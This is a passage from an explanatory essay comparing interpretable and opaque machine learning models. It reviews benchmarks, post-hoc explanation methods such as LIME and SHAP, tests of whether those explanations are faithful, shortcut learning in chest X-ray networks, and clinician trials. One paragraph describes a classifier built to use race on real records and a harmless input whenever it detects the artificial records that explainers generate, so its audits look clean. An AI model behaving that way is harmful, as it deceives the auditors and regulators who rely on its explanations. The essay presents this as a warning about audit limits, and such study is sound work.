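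Even a small decision tree can give a misleading reason. Suppose a tree first checks for fever, then raises an alert for anyone with low blood oxygen, whether or not they have a fever. If a patient has both, the alert would seem to depend on both, although low oxygen alone is enough. *No silver bullet* therefore argues that people should use a computer to work out the reasons even for interpretable models. This is fast for trees and rule lists.

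**Scoring systems** are weighted sums with few inputs and whole-number points. In one that Rudin describes, a person gets one point for being 18 to 24 on release from prison and one for having at least two prior arrests. Two points correspond to a 73.1% risk of another arrest within three years. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression tends to reduce accuracy, so newer methods search directly for the best whole numbers.

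**Additive models** use a curve for each measurement instead of a single weight, so they can show that both very high and very low temperatures are dangerous. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used version, builds the curves from many small trees and can include a few pairs of interacting measurements. Readers can look at each curve separately, but 20 curves are much more to take in than 20 points.

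**Image models with concepts or prototypes.** A concept model first estimates whether an image contains named things, such as a head or legs, and then combines these estimates in a simple way. Steerling's concept layer applies a similar idea to text. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. Given a photograph of a sparrow, it might find that the head and throat resemble those of a known species, and add up the similarities to identify the bird. According to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

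Rudin is right that the model uses the similarities to compute its output. But many opaque layers determine what counts as similar, so an engineer can see that a pedestrian detector matched a shape to a stored image of a leg without knowing whether it responded to the leg's outline or to the shadow beside it.

### What the large comparisons found

Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and colleagues at the business school INSEAD compared readable and opaque models on nearly 100 datasets, covering subjects such as medical diagnosis, pricing and bankruptcy. The readable models were small sets of rules, small trees and linear models with few parameters. The researchers report in INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* that a readable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets, which supports trying one first. Opaque models were more accurate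 on the remaining 30% or so, which is too many datasets to treat as exceptions.

How much accuracy a simpler model loses varies greatly between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using a score where 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, the scores were 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.844 on that second dataset, so much of the loss came from using a linear model rather than from using a readable one.

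Better search does not always make simpler models as accurate as complex ones. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) used an exact method to find the best trees that also treated different groups similarly. The best complex models were still about 4.2 percentage points more accurate than these trees under the same limit on unequal treatment.

*TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark of 51 datasets that researchers keep up to date. Its results are less favourable to readable models than those of the INSEAD study. The table shows four of its tuned models.

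| Model | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Many combined trees | 1,475 | 7.8% |
| TabM | Neural network | 1,455 | 7.7% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,236 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Weighted sum | 882 | 31.4% |

Elo ratings predict how often one model will beat another. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point gap gives the higher-rated model a 91% chance of winning. By the same formula, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets and the linear model on about 97%.

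Elo ratings count a tiny win as much as a large one, so the last column is more useful to a hospital. Suppose an additive score ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who won't 80% of the time. If the best method's error is 15% lower, it gets the order right 83% of the time, which is a real but modest improvement. If a linear score had the same 80%, the best method would typically reach about 86%.

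Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall. For yes/no predictions, though, their lead was slight, most of the other methods performed similarly, and features of a dataset such as its size did not reliably predict which method would do best. A hospital therefore has to try several methods. The study included no opaque models, so it did not measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing a readable one.

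### Pretrained models for tables

Most of these comparisons predate the best current models for tables. TabPFN and similar models train once on huge numbers of artificial tables. A hospital then gives the model its past patients' measurements and outcomes together with a new patient's measurements, and the model predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still understand very little about how it does this.

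Pretrained models have reopened part of the accuracy gap. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 datasets. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) shows that by November 2026 two newer pretrained models, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, were ahead of the other entries on TabArena. In the *TabAbax* (2026) rankings, Kumo-Tabular won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods.

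This is evidence against Rudin's 2025 statement that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems. But the advantage does not extend to all medical data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tested a recent version of TabPFN on two collections of intensive-care records. TabPFN scored 0.792 on MIMIC, compared with 0.819 for XGBoost, and 0.759 on eICU, compared with 0.792. TabPFN was slightly ahead on small diabetes and heart-disease datasets, but by less than the scores typically varied.

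A pretrained model can also help to build a more readable one. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) present a way to do this in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. In the hospital example, their method would first fit one weighted sum of the measurements to a pretrained model's predictions for all past patients. For each new patient, it would then find past patients whom the pretrained model represents similarly and use them to fit a small correction to the weights. The prediction is the corrected sum, so each measurement's contribution can be calculated exactly.

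Over 386 evaluations, this method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the pretrained model TabICLv2 and beat CatBoost in 266. However, the opaque model determines which past patients count as similar. The weights also change from patient to patient, so a doctor can read the explanation for one patient, but the official who approves the score gets no explanation that covers all patients.

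### Asthma and pneumonia

A model can be accurate on past records and still contain a dangerous mistake. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable set of rules learned from the same records included the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

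The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home, depriving them of the care that had made their risk look low. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and worried that it had learned others they couldn't see, so they decided not to use it on patients.

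In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and others retold the story and trained an additive model on the pneumonia records. The problem was directly visible in the model's asthma term, which doctors could correct or remove without retraining the model. This repair is less reliable if another input, such as an inhaler prescription, also indicates that a patient has asthma.

A test on old records measures how well a model predicts what happened under the old treatment, so the most accurate pneumonia model could still have led to worse outcomes. This helps answer a common objection, which *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* attributes to Watson and others, that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. That principle is reasonable, but high accuracy on old records does not show that a model meets it.

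Reading a model helps only if the reader recognises what is wrong with it. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a model's weights did not catch more of its errors than people who did not. Those people were making quick estimates, whereas the pneumonia researchers had time to study the rules and knew how hospitals treat asthma. Before using a score, a hospital should have specialists review every term rather than rely on busy nurses to notice mistakes later.

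### Comparing two models on the same patients

Suppose the hospital tests an opaque model and a simple score on 500 patients who deteriorated. It first adjusts both to raise the same number of false alarms, since either could catch more patients just by raising more alerts.

| | Simple score catches | Simple score misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model catches | 395 | 35 | 430 |
| Opaque model misses | 25 | 45 | 70 |
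| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

The opaque model catches ten more patients, or two percentage points. The 440 patients on whom the models agree do not help to show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 60. The 95% interval for the difference is

(35 − 25) ± 1.96 × √(35 + 25 − (35 − 25)²/500) = 10 ± 15,

or from about −5 to 25 patients. If the models were equally good, they would split 60 disagreements at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time. So the test does not separate them.

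It also does not show that the models are equally good. The opaque model might detect 25 more patients in every 500, which would matter a great deal. If the true difference is two percentage points and the models disagree as often as they did here, the hospital would need about 2,350 deteriorating patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. If 5% of all patients deteriorate, the hospital would need records for about 47,000 patients. Several hospitals could pool their data to reach this.

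The hospital might instead decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, for example three percentage points, or 15 patients in 500. The simple score would pass if the whole interval were below 15. It fails here because the interval extends to 25. If the two models were equally good, the test would need about 1,050 deteriorating patients to give the simple score an 80% chance of passing.

No test can determine how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable, because that depends on the consequences. If one in ten of the extra detections saves a life, the best estimate is that the opaque model saves one more life for every 500 deteriorating patients. The hospital has to weigh this against the benefit of a readable score, in which specialists can find and correct mistakes. It could estimate that benefit by counting how many errors reviewers find in each model and how many patients those errors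 would have affected.

The 60 disagreements are also worth reading one by one. If many of the 35 patients whom only the opaque model caught were young people with infections, the simple score may need a term that combines age and temperature. Rudin recommends this kind of repeated improvement. Crook and colleagues reasonably reply that such work takes time and expertise, and that a fair comparison would give researchers the same resources to explain the opaque model.

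A larger gap would change the decision. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models, one that detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests using five measurements and another that detects 85% using hundreds. Among 500 patients with imminent arrests, the second would detect 50 more. The paper first responds that such gaps often reflect too little investment in readable models. That is a good reason to try harder to build one before choosing, but if the gap remains after a serious attempt, I think the hospital has a strong case for the opaque model.

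### Images, speech and language

Searching for a simpler model is much less likely to succeed when the inputs are pixels, sound waves or words. Crook and colleagues argue that good performance on such data depends on hidden patterns, which are complicated combinations of inputs that predict the answer but are hard to describe. For example, nobody can write down how to recognise a pedestrian from six million pixel values, even though almost everyone can recognise one. Even if people could define some useful features by hand, there might be too many to list.

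Making only the last step readable does not solve this problem. Suppose a network turns each camera image into 500 numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers decides whether a pedestrian is present. The sum is simple, but an engineer learns almost nothing from knowing that number 212 had the largest weight. Naming the numbers "leg" or "head" helps only if the network detects those things reliably, which the engineer must test separately.

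The vehicle's manufacturer can still keep the opaque part as small as possible. A readable rule could apply the brakes whenever the detector reports a person less than 40 metres ahead with at least 60% confidence. After a crash, investigators could tell whether the rule's conditions for braking were too strict or the detector had missed the person. If the detector missed the person, they would need another way to find out why.

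## Explaining an opaque model after training, and testing the explanation

Investigators who want to know why a detector missed a pedestrian can apply a post-hoc method, but the explanation may not be faithful to the model. Madsen and colleagues attribute this problem to ordinary training, which optimizes a network for accurate predictions but does not connect those predictions to the inputs or concepts later used to explain them. The explanation therefore needs to be tested as well as the model.

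### Four methods and what they cost

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the opaque model around one case. For a hospital patient, it makes many copies of the record with altered measurements, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence. The explanation is the set of fitted weights, which define the simple formula that best imitates the model near this patient.

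This takes hundreds or thousands of model runs, and the answer depends on how close the copies are to the original. Suppose the risk is lowest at 37 °C and rises on both sides, more steeply for fever. For a patient at 36.5 °C, copies within 0.2 degrees show that a higher temperature lowers the risk, but copies that vary by three degrees can show the opposite.

SHAP answers a different question: "How should we divide the gap between this patient's score and the average score among the measurements?" It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Imagine revealing the patient's measurements to the model one at a time and noting how much the score changes at each step. A measurement's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order. Bassan and colleagues write it as

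φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S have the patient's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With n inputs there are 2^n sets, and an exact calculation can require v for every set. The hospital's 20 measurements give 1,048,576 sets, and averaging each over 100 past patients takes about 105 million model runs. Some models allow shortcuts. In a weighted sum, for example, a measurement's Shapley value is its weight times the patient's value minus the average, with the subtraction done first. For other models, software usually samples the sets. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, used 500 sampled sets and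 100 sampled background cases, or about 50,000 runs per explanation.

Gradient heat maps show how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel, using as much computation as a few ordinary runs. But when a detector is almost certain, a slight change to any pixel may barely affect the output, even if the network relied on that pixel. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by fading the image in from black, often in 20 or more steps, and averaging the gradients across those steps. Grad-CAM produces coarser maps, using the last layer that retains position information to highlight the areas where that layer detected patterns that raised the score.

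A counterfactual example is a similar case with the opposite output, such as "with a blood oxygen level of 95% instead of 91%, there would have been no alert". Finding the smallest input change that reverses a neural network's output is NP-complete, so practical methods search for a small change that may not be the smallest. Running the model once on the changed input confirms that the output reverses. One patient can have many counterfactuals, and none of them is medical advice, because changing a reading does not treat the disease behind it.

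### How interactions disappear

Suppose one model raises an alert if a patient has both sign A and sign B, and another raises it if the patient has either. The patient has both signs, so both models output 1. To remove a sign, we set it to a baseline of 0.

| Signs present | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In "A and B", adding A raises the output by 1 only if B has already been added. In "A or B", adding A raises the output by 1 only if B has not been added yet. A's average contribution over the two orders is therefore 0.5 in both models, and the same holds for B. The two models get identical Shapley values, although removing one of the two signs changes the output of "A and B" from 1 to 0 and leaves the output of "A or B" at 1.

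Other methods can also hide the difference between "A and B" and "A or B". If we write the two models as A × B and A + B − A × B, Integrated Gradients also gives A and B 0.5 each in both models. So does a LIME-style fit that weights the four combinations of A and B equally. A counterfactual shows the difference, because reversing the output of "A and B" takes one change and reversing the output of "A or B" takes two.

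The credit each sign gets also depends on the baseline. If the baseline for B is 1, A gets all the credit in "A and B", and neither sign gets any in "A or B". A doctor who sees "heart rate: 0.5, temperature: 0.5" cannot tell from those numbers whether treating the fever alone would have stopped the alert.

### Agreement with the model near the case

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the input slightly and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. If the explanation suggests that a faster heartbeat raises the score, but the score falls when the heartbeat is made faster, the explanation fails the test.

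Bilodeau and colleagues ran this test on five tables of data and three collections of images. They trained ten networks for each and sampled 20 cases. For each case, they varied one input at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded whether increasing or decreasing it gave the higher output on average. Then they tried to predict which direction it was from the explanation. They also tested whether explanations could identify the inputs to which the output was most sensitive.

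SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did on the images. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tables are often fairly simple, which makes gradients a better guide.

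The result for images is less damaging than it sounds, because the test treated each pixel as a separate input. An engineer wants to know whether the detector responded to a leg or a shadow, and a method could get many individual pixels wrong and still mark the right area. The test fits the hospital case well, since a doctor might ask about one measurement.

### Randomised weights

A heat map that shows what a network has learned should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomizing an image classifier block by block, from the output back to the input, until all 17 blocks were random. A heat-map method fails the test if its map stays the same.

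Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed even after all the trained weights had been randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks. But when they took into account whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop.

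The outline remains because Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, which leaves the image visible in the heat map. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced strikingly similar pictures. People who judge a heat map by whether it outlines the right object can therefore mistake a picture of the input for an explanation of the model.

In a second test, networks trained on shuffled labels memorised over 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

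These results do not settle which method to use. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. It also passed on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* by Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020). They passed a method if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. Five of the eight methods failed for a network that detects collapsed lungs, and two failed for one that detects pneumonia.

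An engineer should therefore repeat the test on the actual detector. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts it for object detectors. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since even a meaningless pattern would pass if it depended on the weights.

### Stability under small changes

If two patients differ only by one heartbeat per minute and a model gives them the same score, very different explanations for those scores are a warning sign. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Ghorbani and others and by Slack and others in which common methods, including LIME and SHAP, gave unstable explanations.

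An explanation may change because of the method that produced it. LIME alters measurements at random, so it can give different explanations for the same patient on two runs. The model can also cause the change. Suppose a score equals the larger of two scaled measurements. If they change from 0.80 and 0.79 to 0.79 and 0.80, the score stays at 0.80 but now depends entirely on the second measurement instead of the first, so a faithful explanation has to change too. The hospital should first rerun the method on an unchanged record, and then alter the measurements to see whether the model has begun to rely on a different one.

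Arun and colleagues tested a more demanding kind of stability by training the same network design twice from different random starting points and comparing the two heat maps for each X-ray. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the eight heat-map methods averaged between 0.18 and 0.64 for collapsed lungs, while networks trained to outline the collapsed area scored 0.98. For pneumonia, the heat maps ranged from 0.27 to 0.84, and networks trained to draw a box around the disease scored 0.80.

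The two networks may use different evidence, so low similarity between their maps does not prove that either map is wrong. It does limit what a doctor can learn about the disease from a map. Madsen and colleagues make a similar point about the Rashomon set, arguing that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary if an equally accurate model would have had a different one.

### Agreement between methods

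Many practitioners run several explanation methods and hope they agree. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees minded when methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, their order of importance, or the direction of their effect, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things.

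One simple measure of agreement between two explanations is the share of top inputs they have in common. If two methods each pick five of the hospital's 20 measurements and three are the same, the agreement is 60%. Picking at random would give 25% on average.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlations were below 0.5 even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

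Two explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty, because they may measure different things, as a gradient and a Shapley value do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and alter the inputs in the same way before interpreting a difference. Some differences do come from biases in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six methods on language classifiers for a tendency to favour certain words or positions in the text regardless of what the model is doing.

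Explanations also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with the same predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between trees, linear models and networks. If a hospital replaced one type with another, its alerts might stay the same while the reasons given for them changed greatly.

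Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are faithful to the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on both "A and B" and "A or B", but neither method's output distinguishes the two functions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare practitioners a difficult choice between conflicting explanations, but it could also remove a useful warning without making either explanation more faithful.

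### Recovery of a planted fault

None of these tests measures whether an explanation would expose a serious fault, which is what matters most to a safety reviewer. Researchers can test this by training a model with a known fault. The explanation method fails if it misses the fault, or if it indicates the fault in a model that doesn't have it.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the model at first, and three still did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This was a favourable test for LIME because snow is easy to see and nearly half the students had already thought of it.

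In 2022 Adebayo and others tested whether explanation methods could reveal a model's reliance on planted cues that the user did not know about. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues that nobody can point to, such as a blurred background. Some methods also indicated that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

A developer can deliberately hide a fault. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. In 2020 Slack and others exploited this by building a classifier that used race for real people but switched to a harmless input whenever a record looked artificial. The explanations then showed the harmless input as the basis for the decisions. A regulator who receives only a supplier's explanations has no protection against this.

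Medical researchers often use an easier test, checking whether a heat map marks the diseased area. The results are poor. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 marked the right slice, and none marked the core of the lesion. Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the best scored 0.22 out of 1 for marking the right pixels. Marking the same average area on every X-ray scored 0.14, and a network trained to outline the affected area scored 0.40.

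A hospital that wants to locate disease should therefore use a network trained to locate it. But these results are weaker evidence that the heat maps are unfaithful, because if a network relied on something outside the lesion, a faithful map would mark that instead.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the poor results of SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not limited to particular datasets. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. A linear method treats each input separately whenever the model is a sum of separate curves. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

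Suppose two models predict risk from heart rate alone. Both give a risk of 0.3 at a heart rate of 90 and average 0.2 over past patients, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 in each. Yet near 90, risk may rise with heart rate in one model and fall in the other. The attribution compares the patient with cases far from 90, so it doesn't necessarily show how risk changes near 90.

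The theorem extends this to many inputs. Take any two behaviours near a case, such as "rises" and "falls", and any rule for choosing between them from the attribution alone. If the models under consideration are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right when the second is. A coin flip gets 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee better than random guessing.

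A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing the input will increase the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of cancer trials in which researchers made the second mistake, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but the experiments on eight datasets suggest that attributions also often fail for the networks people train. The researchers also proved an average-case result for the very simple models a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under their conditions, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

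Attribution still works for linear models, and a plain gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered cases. Assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether a 5% change in ten inputs together can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but for a single input their formula gives only about five. A doctor who asks whether heart rate mattered could see the score recalculated at several heart rates.

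### Chest X-rays that revealed the hospital

Researchers have found serious faults in real medical networks, and these cases show how much explanations helped to find them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of the systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

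On new images from the same two systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it 93.1% of the time. In the third system, Indiana, the figure fell to 81.5%, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking patients only by which hospital they came from was right 86.1% of the time.

The network could easily do something similar. The researchers trained a second network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

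These heat maps showed how a network could recognise the hospital, but it took a separate experiment to show that the pneumonia network relied on that information. For this experiment, the researchers built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training | Correct rankings, same hospitals | Correct rankings, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
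| 5% at both | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 89.9% | 64.1% |

As the difference between the hospitals grew, the network appeared to perform better at the hospitals where it was trained but did worse elsewhere. Only the test on outside data revealed this drop.

Scoring a network separately within each hospital system is a simpler check that would have exposed part of the original problem. When Zech and colleagues did this, the first network ranked only 80.5% of pairs correctly at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH. Its pooled score of 93.1% came largely from comparing patients across hospitals. Any developer who pools data can run this check without an explanation method or data from a new hospital.

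People found another cue by looking through the images. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. So even a network trained and used in a single hospital can learn to predict pneumonia from the department rather than from signs of disease.

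Explanations played a larger part in the second case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of network many groups had published early in the pandemic. Its positive images came mostly from scientific publications and websites, and its negative ones from a single American hospital, so the network could use any difference between the sources, instead of signs of disease, to tell them apart. The network lost half its performance on images from other hospitals.

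The outside test showed that the network had a problem, and the heat maps suggested possible causes. They sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked left-right labels, arrows, image corners and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then tested these possible causes by editing the images. Swapping the left-right labels between one positive and one negative X-ray multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and found that swapping the labels had a significantly larger effect.

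They also trained another network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse, in effect creating visual counterfactuals. It altered labels and image borders as well as the lungs. DeGrave told Physics World that the edited images usually fooled the original networks (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*).

A network can pass a test on images from new hospitals for the wrong reasons if it relies on cues that also appear there. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and the patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

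Heat maps show where a cue is, so they also fail to reveal cues that affect the whole image, such as a slight increase in sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that are each built to detect one kind of cue. In one public COVID-19 collection, they detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. They detected no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

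Engineers could follow the same sequence for the pedestrian detector. They would test it in a city that supplied no training images, use heat maps to guess what it relies on, and then edit the images to check those guesses. If the maps often mark the kerb, moving or erasing the kerb will show whether the detector depends on it.

### Effects on people's decisions

Developers can take weeks to investigate a suspicious heat map, but a doctor has only minutes and usually sees the explanation for just one patient. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised using explanations this way. A heat map may show that a part of the lung mattered without showing what about it mattered, so doctors have to guess, and they may well assume that the network relied on the same feature they would have. Ghassemi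 and her colleagues advise hospitals to rely on thorough testing instead, and to keep explanations for developers and auditors who look for faults across many cases.

The best-known trial mostly supports them. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and others, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without help, 2.9 percentage points higher with a normal model's predictions, and 4.4 points higher than without help when they also saw heat maps.

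Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used a deliberately biased model without heat maps, and by 9.1 points with them. The 95% interval for the difference between these drops, −2.7 to 7.2 points, includes zero. Heat maps may have helped a little, but they did not prevent the biased model from making clinicians less accurate.

A trial by Prinster and others (2024) suggests why. They gave 220 doctors AI advice about chest X-rays, with either a highlighted region or similar images from past patients. When the advice was right, doctors who saw highlighted regions were correct 92.8% of the time, and those who saw similar images 85.3%. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The highlighted region made doctors more likely to follow good advice but did not help them reject bad advice.

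Trials from 2025 are somewhat more encouraging. Chanda and others had 76 dermatologists examine 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both diagnoses, was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that explained its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms than with one that gave only a diagnosis. The improvement was small and measured on few images. It also suggests a reply to Ghassemi and colleagues, which is that an explanation naming a recognised sign of melanoma leaves the doctor less to guess than a coloured patch does.

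Hur and others (2025) compared three ways of giving 63 doctors advice about ordering blood before an operation. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), the doctors averaged 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with SHAP values, and 0.73 with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. These scores measure how much the doctors accepted the advice, not how good it was. Greater acceptance helps patients only when the advice is right, and a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can harm them by making doctors more likely to follow it.

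Unlike Ghassemi and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because DeGrave and colleagues used explanations in their COVID-19 study to audit a model before anyone relied on it, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues also accept. The study gives no reason to think that a doctor would have noticed the fault from seeing one of those heat maps beside one patient's result.

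A hospital can check this by adding a group that sees the opaque model's score with an explanation to the staff test described earlier. If that group catches no more of the model's errors than the staff who see only the score, the hospital should show the explanations only to its reviewers. The pedestrian detector doesn't need this trial, because the vehicle has to brake before anyone could read a heat map.

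## Safety evidence for a model that cannot be fully explained

Engineers who cannot explain a pedestrian detector can still test it, prove some facts about it, and limit the harm its mistakes can do. Safety engineers used all three methods long before neural networks, but they could also read the software they were checking.

### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

For a conventional safety-critical system, engineers list the hazards, write requirements to prevent them, and link each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. If a vehicle must brake for any object less than 20 metres ahead, for example, an engineer can point to the line of code that compares the distance with 20. Engineers can also use the links to find code that serves no requirement and may do something nobody wanted. When a requirement changes, the links show which code to rewrite and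 which tests to repeat.

Safety requirements for a detector that learns from data cannot be traced to individual weights. The training images have to serve in place of a definition of a pedestrian, and no single weight corresponds to "children" or "people in wheelchairs".

Other conventional engineering practices are much less useful for neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests have run every line of code, but a single image runs nearly every line of a network's code while testing only one input. Retraining a network to fix one fault can change every weight, so the old version's test results do not strictly apply to the new one.

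Engineers can still trace requirements to the training data, for example by checking that it includes enough examples of wheelchair users at night. But they have to observe the network's behaviour to find out whether it learned what they intended.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, and encounters do not influence one another. The chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, engineers can rule out any miss rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

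(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For a small miss rate p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n after n encounters without a miss. After 30,000 such encounters, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000. One miss raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so they would need about 47,000 encounters to make the same claim.

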